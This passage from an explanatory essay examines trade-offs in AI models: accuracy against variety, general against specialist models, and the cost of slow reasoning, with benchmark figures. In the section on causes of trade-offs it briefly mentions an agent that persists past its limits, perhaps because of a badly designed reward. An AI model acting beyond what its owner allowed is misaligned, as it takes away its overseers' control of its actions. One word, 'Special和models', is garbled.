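Another of their proofs uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Mohsin and colleagues conclude that a model must be wrong infinitely often, but their proof allows only "yes" or "no" as answers. A system could run the program for an hour, answer "yes" if it stops and "I don't know" if it doesn't, and never be wrong.

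Their limit on learning arbitrary facts is also too strong as stated. They claim that learning m unrelated yes-or-no facts with an error of at most ε takes a number of examples proportional to m/ε², which grows without limit as ε shrinks. But if there are 1,000 facts and the examples are correct and drawn at random, a learner that stores each example has a 95% chance of learning every fact after about 10,000 examples.

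Mohsin and colleagues also describe a trade-off between creativity and factuality. They argue that a low temperature gives accurate but repetitive text, while a high one gives more variety and more errors. This trade-off is real when only the temperature of a given model changes, but a better model can lose much less accuracy from the same change. If a model assigns odds of 9 to 1 to the right answer over a single wrong one, doubling the temperature reduces the odds to 3 to 1 and accuracy from 90% to 75%. If a better model assigns odds of 10,000 to 1, doubling the temperature reduces them to 100 to 1, and accuracy is still 99%.

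A model can vary its answers without making errors when a question has several correct ones. A writer can also use a high temperature to produce ideas and a separate check to remove false claims. Variety and accuracy strictly conflict only when a question has one right answer, because varied answers must then include wrong ones.

### Missing information, finite resources and training choices

The conflicts in this field have different causes, and each cause calls for a different remedy.

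| Cause | Examples | What can relax the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Identical messages from shopkeepers and thieves; noise that looks like a real change | Another observation or outside evidence |
| Finite resources | Quick answers against long reasoning; two skills that share one weight | More time, computation or parameters |
| Training choices | Keeping only one of several correct methods; guessing because tests reward it | A different reward, method or set of examples |

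Experiments can help tell these causes apart. If extra computation on the same input improves both properties, limited resources were at least part of the problem. If a new training method improves both with the same amount of computation, the old method caused the trade-off. If the system can't distinguish two situations that require different responses, neither change will help. The bounds on regret in bandit problems, the optimality of Wald's test and the hallucination bound for calibrated models all concern facts that the system hasn't yet observed, so they are examples of missing information.

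One conflict can have several causes. The attacked photographs that no longer match their labels lack information, the small model's slope reflects a lack of parameters, and the gain from dropout came from better training. An agent that persists past its limits may have learned to do so from a badly designed reward, but it may also not know whether its owner would have allowed an exception.

Resources can sometimes supply missing information, as when an agent spends a few seconds opening a shop's current returns policy.

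## Whether larger and better-trained models escape the trade-offs

New language models usually beat their predecessors at mathematics, programming and general knowledge all at once, so one might suspect that capable models no longer sacrifice one ability for another.

### One factor behind many test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single factor, general intelligence, to explain this. Language models show the same pattern more strongly. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) compared 591 models on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, whereas tests of human ability typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. One general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores.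 Models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor (a correlation of 0.54), with the steepest gains below about 10 billion parameters.

The factor may look stronger than it is. Nine of the 12 tests came from a single exam, MMLU, and none tested spatial ability.

A broader analysis from 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation between models. The first component captured about half of the variation. The second separated agentic tasks, such as office work and operating a computer, from understanding video and solving very hard mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models were at the agentic end, hence "Claudiness" in the title, and several OpenAI models, including GPT-5, were at the other. The second component was only slightly larger than random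 data would produce.

These percentages depend heavily on which models and tests are included. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between benchmarks that cover a long period. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first component explained 90% of the variance for 19 models on five benchmarks. On a set of four benchmarks, the share fell from 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived.

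Krakauer takes the fall as a hint that models are beginning to specialise, some in long chains of reasoning and others in broad recall, though he accepts that four models are too few to confirm it. The evidence is very weak, because unrelated random scores for four models on four tests would give a first component that explains about 60% of the variance on average.

### What a general factor leaves out

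Models can show a strong general factor even when each one faces a strict trade-off. Across the nine invented systems that divided a budget between speed and accuracy, a single component accounts for 96% of the variance, yet each system can gain a point of speed only by losing a point of accuracy.

Epoch AI's analysis also does not account for speed. When a model has several reasoning settings, Epoch AI keeps its best score on each benchmark, so an answer that took ten minutes counts the same as one that took a second. The benchmarks reward correct answers and give a model no credit for varying its solutions, succeeding every time, or stopping at the limit of its authority.

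The general factor might not reflect a single ability. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, where one underlying ability drives every score, with a "contingent" one, where developers have to work on each skill separately and do so because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Claude's profile is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

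If the contingent account is right, skills compete for the developer's money and training effort. Budgets have grown so fast that most skills could improve every year despite this competition. A developer whose budget stopped growing would have to choose which skills to improve.

### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

Specialised models offer a better test, because their developers gave up breadth for depth. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters, on a large collection of financial text. Later that year, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared BloombergGPT with GPT-4. The last row of the table gives accuracy, and the other rows give F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed items and false alarms.

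| Task | Best of three earlier general models | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 50 | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment on a specific aspect | 53.1 | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying headlines | 79.4 | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in agreements | 61.0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Questions about financial reports | 36.3 | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

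BloombergGPT beat the earlier general models on four of the five tasks, and GPT-4 then beat BloombergGPT on four of the five. Narrow training still helped in some cases. A conditional random field, a statistical method much older than large language models, did best at finding names. It scored 82.7 after training on similar financial agreements, but only 17.2 after training on general text. GPT-4 attempted all five tasks without retraining.

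Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, explain this history by a trade-off between three properties: generality (G), accuracy (A) and simplicity (S). They draw it with the formula

S = 1 − (A^α + G^α)^β

where α and β set the shape of the curve. With invented values of α = 2 and β = ½, a specialist with an accuracy of 0.6 and a generality of 0.2 has a simplicity of 0.37. A generalist with 0.65 and 0.6 has a simplicity of 0.12. On this account, GPT-4 beat the specialist on both accuracy and generality because it was a far more complex system, and a chat box hid the complexity from its users.

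Hasan and colleagues argue that somebody still has to deal with that complexity. At Morgan Stanley, an adviser gets a meeting summary, a draft email and updated client records about 40 seconds after a conversation, work that used to take half an hour. The system relies on data pipelines that meet the regulator's rules, procedures for managing the model's risks, and an oversight group.

The argument about organisations is more convincing than the formula, which nobody fitted to data. Hasan and colleagues define complexity to include all the effort of creating, understanding, deploying and maintaining a model, so they could almost always find more of it in whichever model did better. BloombergGPT is also a weak example of lost generality, because roughly half of its training text was general and Li and colleagues describe it as matching or beating other models on some general tests.

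### Specialists since 2025

To test the account, one would hold a model's size fixed and change only its training. Google came close with MedGemma, a medical version of its open Gemma 3 models, which Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, describe. With 4 billion parameters, MedGemma scored 64.1% on questions from medical licensing exams, compared with 52.4% for Gemma 3 at the same size. It lost only a little on general benchmarks. (The medical gains were uneven, and its score in college biology fell from 77.8% to 70.8%.)

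So the trade-off at fixed size was mild, and the way Google mixed the data probably helped. When it trained the language model on medical images, it gave them a weight of only 12% and used Gemma 3's original material for the rest. This method, called replay, protected old skills in the experiments on forgetting.

Larger general models still won on medical text. On the licensing questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 93.9% and MedGemma's 27-billion-parameter version 86.2%. The result reversed on most of the images:

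| Task | MedGemma, 4 billion | Gemma 3, 4 billion | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from an unfamiliar source (CheXpert) | 48.1 | 32.6 | 37.0 |
| Tissue samples | 69.8 | 37.1 | 42.7 |
| Retina photographs | 64.9 | 14.4 | 27.7 |
| Skin conditions | 71.8 | 52.5 | 81.0 |

Google was testing its own product against general models from 2025, and MedGemma had trained on images from the same sources as three of these four tests. The X-ray test was the exception, so its result is the most persuasive. MedGemma was also far cheaper. The most expensive model in the comparison had 500 times the computing cost of MedGemma's small version.

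Independent comparisons give mixed results. In *MEDSYN* (2026), a test of complex clinical cases, medical models averaged 64.1% in cardiology and respiratory medicine, compared with 60.0% for proprietary general models and 46.2% for open general models with ten times as many parameters. But the proprietary models' scores varied less across the eight specialties. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma did well at classifying disorders and recalling facts, but scored 81.7% on treatment plans, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 96.2%.

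Most other medical models in *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* did not outperform several general models. The paper warns against concluding that medical training failed, since the models also differed in age, size and design.

In finance, a newer underlying model seems to help more than specialisation. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested how well models find errors in financial documents. Dianjin-R1-7B, a finance model built on Qwen2.5-7B, had an F1 of 15.8, which was higher than its base model's score. Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of about the same size, had an F1 of 40.0.

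*From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) compared stock-market forecasts from specialist and general models. The specialist models did better at one of two time horizons, where the correlation between their forecasts and returns was higher by at most 0.013. There was no reliable difference at the other horizon, and general Qwen models had the best individual results at both.

Specialising also doesn't have to reduce a model's general skill much. *Agentar-Fin-R1* (2025) claims that its 32-billion-parameter finance model matches or beats general reasoning models of similar size on mathematics and science, scoring 93.8% on one mathematics test.

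Hasan and colleagues' account fits the rise of general models, but at a given size the loss from specialising can be small if the developer keeps some general data in the training set. Special和models do best where they have seen material that general models lack, so their advantage comes partly from that extra information. A general model trained on the same images could gain the same advantage. Until then, using both kinds together may work better. In *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that general and specialist models working together outperformed either kind alone on three clinical decision tasks.

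### Four ways to make slow thinking cheaper

Size alone has mixed effects on the trade-offs. Larger models can forget less, and double descent shows that they need not be erratic. But smaller models are often at least as consistent across runs, and they make up most of the frontier of runtime against accuracy. Much of the improvement in speed has come from better ways of using slow reasoning.

In *distillation*, a large model writes worked solutions and a smaller one learns to imitate them. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 solved 72.6% of AIME 2024 problems, while the same base model trained directly by reinforcement learning solved 47.0%. The smaller model is cheaper to run, but someone first has to train the large one and use it to generate several hundred thousand examples. A distilled model may also still write long chains of reasoning,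 so each token costs less but the number of tokens may not fall. In 2024, researchers at Meta trained a model to skip the reasoning and give only the final answer. This worked on several tasks but failed on step-by-step arithmetic, where the model needs the intermediate results to reach the answer.

*Effort settings* put a fast and a slow worker in one set of weights. A method that Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck published in 2025 states a target length in the prompt and uses the reward

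r = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − α × |target length − actual length|

With α set to 0.0003, missing the target by 1,000 tokens reduces the score by 0.3 points, so the model learns to solve what it can within the requested length. Such settings let users move along a model's frontier without switching models, and GPT-5.6 Sol got most of its gain on AIME even at low effort. But someone must choose the setting, usually before knowing how hard the task is.

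With *routing*, software makes that choice, sending easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. In the practitioner's guide *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Roitman (2026) estimates that a small model built for fixed choices, such as whether an email is spam, can answer in 10 to 70 milliseconds. A large language model typically takes half a second to five seconds and can cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision. In exchange for their speed, the small models can't write free text.

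Suppose a fast model takes 0.05 seconds, a slow one takes 2 seconds, and every request goes to the fast model first. If the fast model sends the hard requests, a fifth of the total, to the slow one, the average wait is 0.45 seconds. The hard requests wait 2.05 seconds, slightly longer than if they had gone straight to the slow model.

Accuracy depends on which requests the router passes to the slow model. If the fast model answers 80 questions in 100 correctly and the slow one answers those 80 and 15 more, a router that passes on exactly the fast model's 20 errors gets 95 right while using the slow model for only a fifth of the questions. A router that passes on 20 at random gets 83 right on average. Routing therefore needs discrimination, the same ability that lets a model abstain on the right questions.

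Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou built such a system, FrugalGPT, in 2023. On each of three datasets, it matched the best single model's performance and cost between 59% and 98% less. The largest saving was on financial headlines, where the best single model was GPT-4. A router can also fail. The day after GPT-5 launched in August 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a fault in the router had made the model seem much less intelligent for part of the launch day.

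*Learned stopping* decides during the reasoning whether to continue. Nearly two-thirds of reasoning tokens in one set of open models came after accuracy had peaked, so stopping earlier could avoid many of these tokens. In 2025, researchers at New York University trained a small classifier to read a model's internal activity each time it reached an intermediate answer and estimate whether that answer was right. Stopping once the estimate was high enough cut tokens by 24% without reducing accuracy. This resembles Wald's test, but with a learned estimate in place of exact odds, so the rule depends on how accurate the estimate is. The classifier needs labelled examples, and on an unfamiliar kind of problem it may rate a wrong answer as probably right and stop the model there.

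### What happens to the savings

The research group MIT FutureTech found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance was falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Over the same period, the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18. The first figure is for a fixed level of performance, while the second is for whichever models are best at the time. If the price of a token falls to a fifth and the newest model writes 20 times as many tokens, a run costs four times as much.

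Users have therefore used much of the gain to get performance that wasn't available earlier, instead of getting the old performance with fewer resources. Hasan and colleagues expect this whenever a general-purpose input gets cheaper, as steam power and computer chips did. People use more of it, including for jobs that weren't worth doing before.

The best available performance still costs more. *FrontierFinance* (2026) tested agents on 220 investment-research questions and graded the answers against more than 11,000 criteria. The best open model, Kimi K3, scored 46.4%, close to the leading models, at 4.5 times lower cost. A firm that needs the last few points has to pay several times as much, which is consistent with diminishing returns.

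Prices per token or per attempt can mislead, because a cheap model may need several attempts. If attempts are independent and a user tries until one succeeds, the average cost of a completed task is

(price of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

In a hypothetical example, one model costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, while another costs $2 and succeeds 90% of the time.

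| Cost of checking an attempt | Cheap model, per completed task | Expensive model, per completed task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.25 | $2.22 |
| $5 of someone's time | $12.75 | $7.78 |

The cheap model is the better buy for a programmer whose tests run automatically, but not for a lawyer who has to read every draft. As models get cheaper, checking their work makes up more of the total cost, so reliability becomes more valuable relative to a low price.

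The formula makes weak models look better than they are in two ways. First, if the cheap model always fails on the same 60% of tasks, retrying will never complete them. Second, the formula assumes that the check catches every failure and that failed attempts do no harm. For an agent that issues refunds or deletes files, the price should also include the cost of repairing its mistakes.
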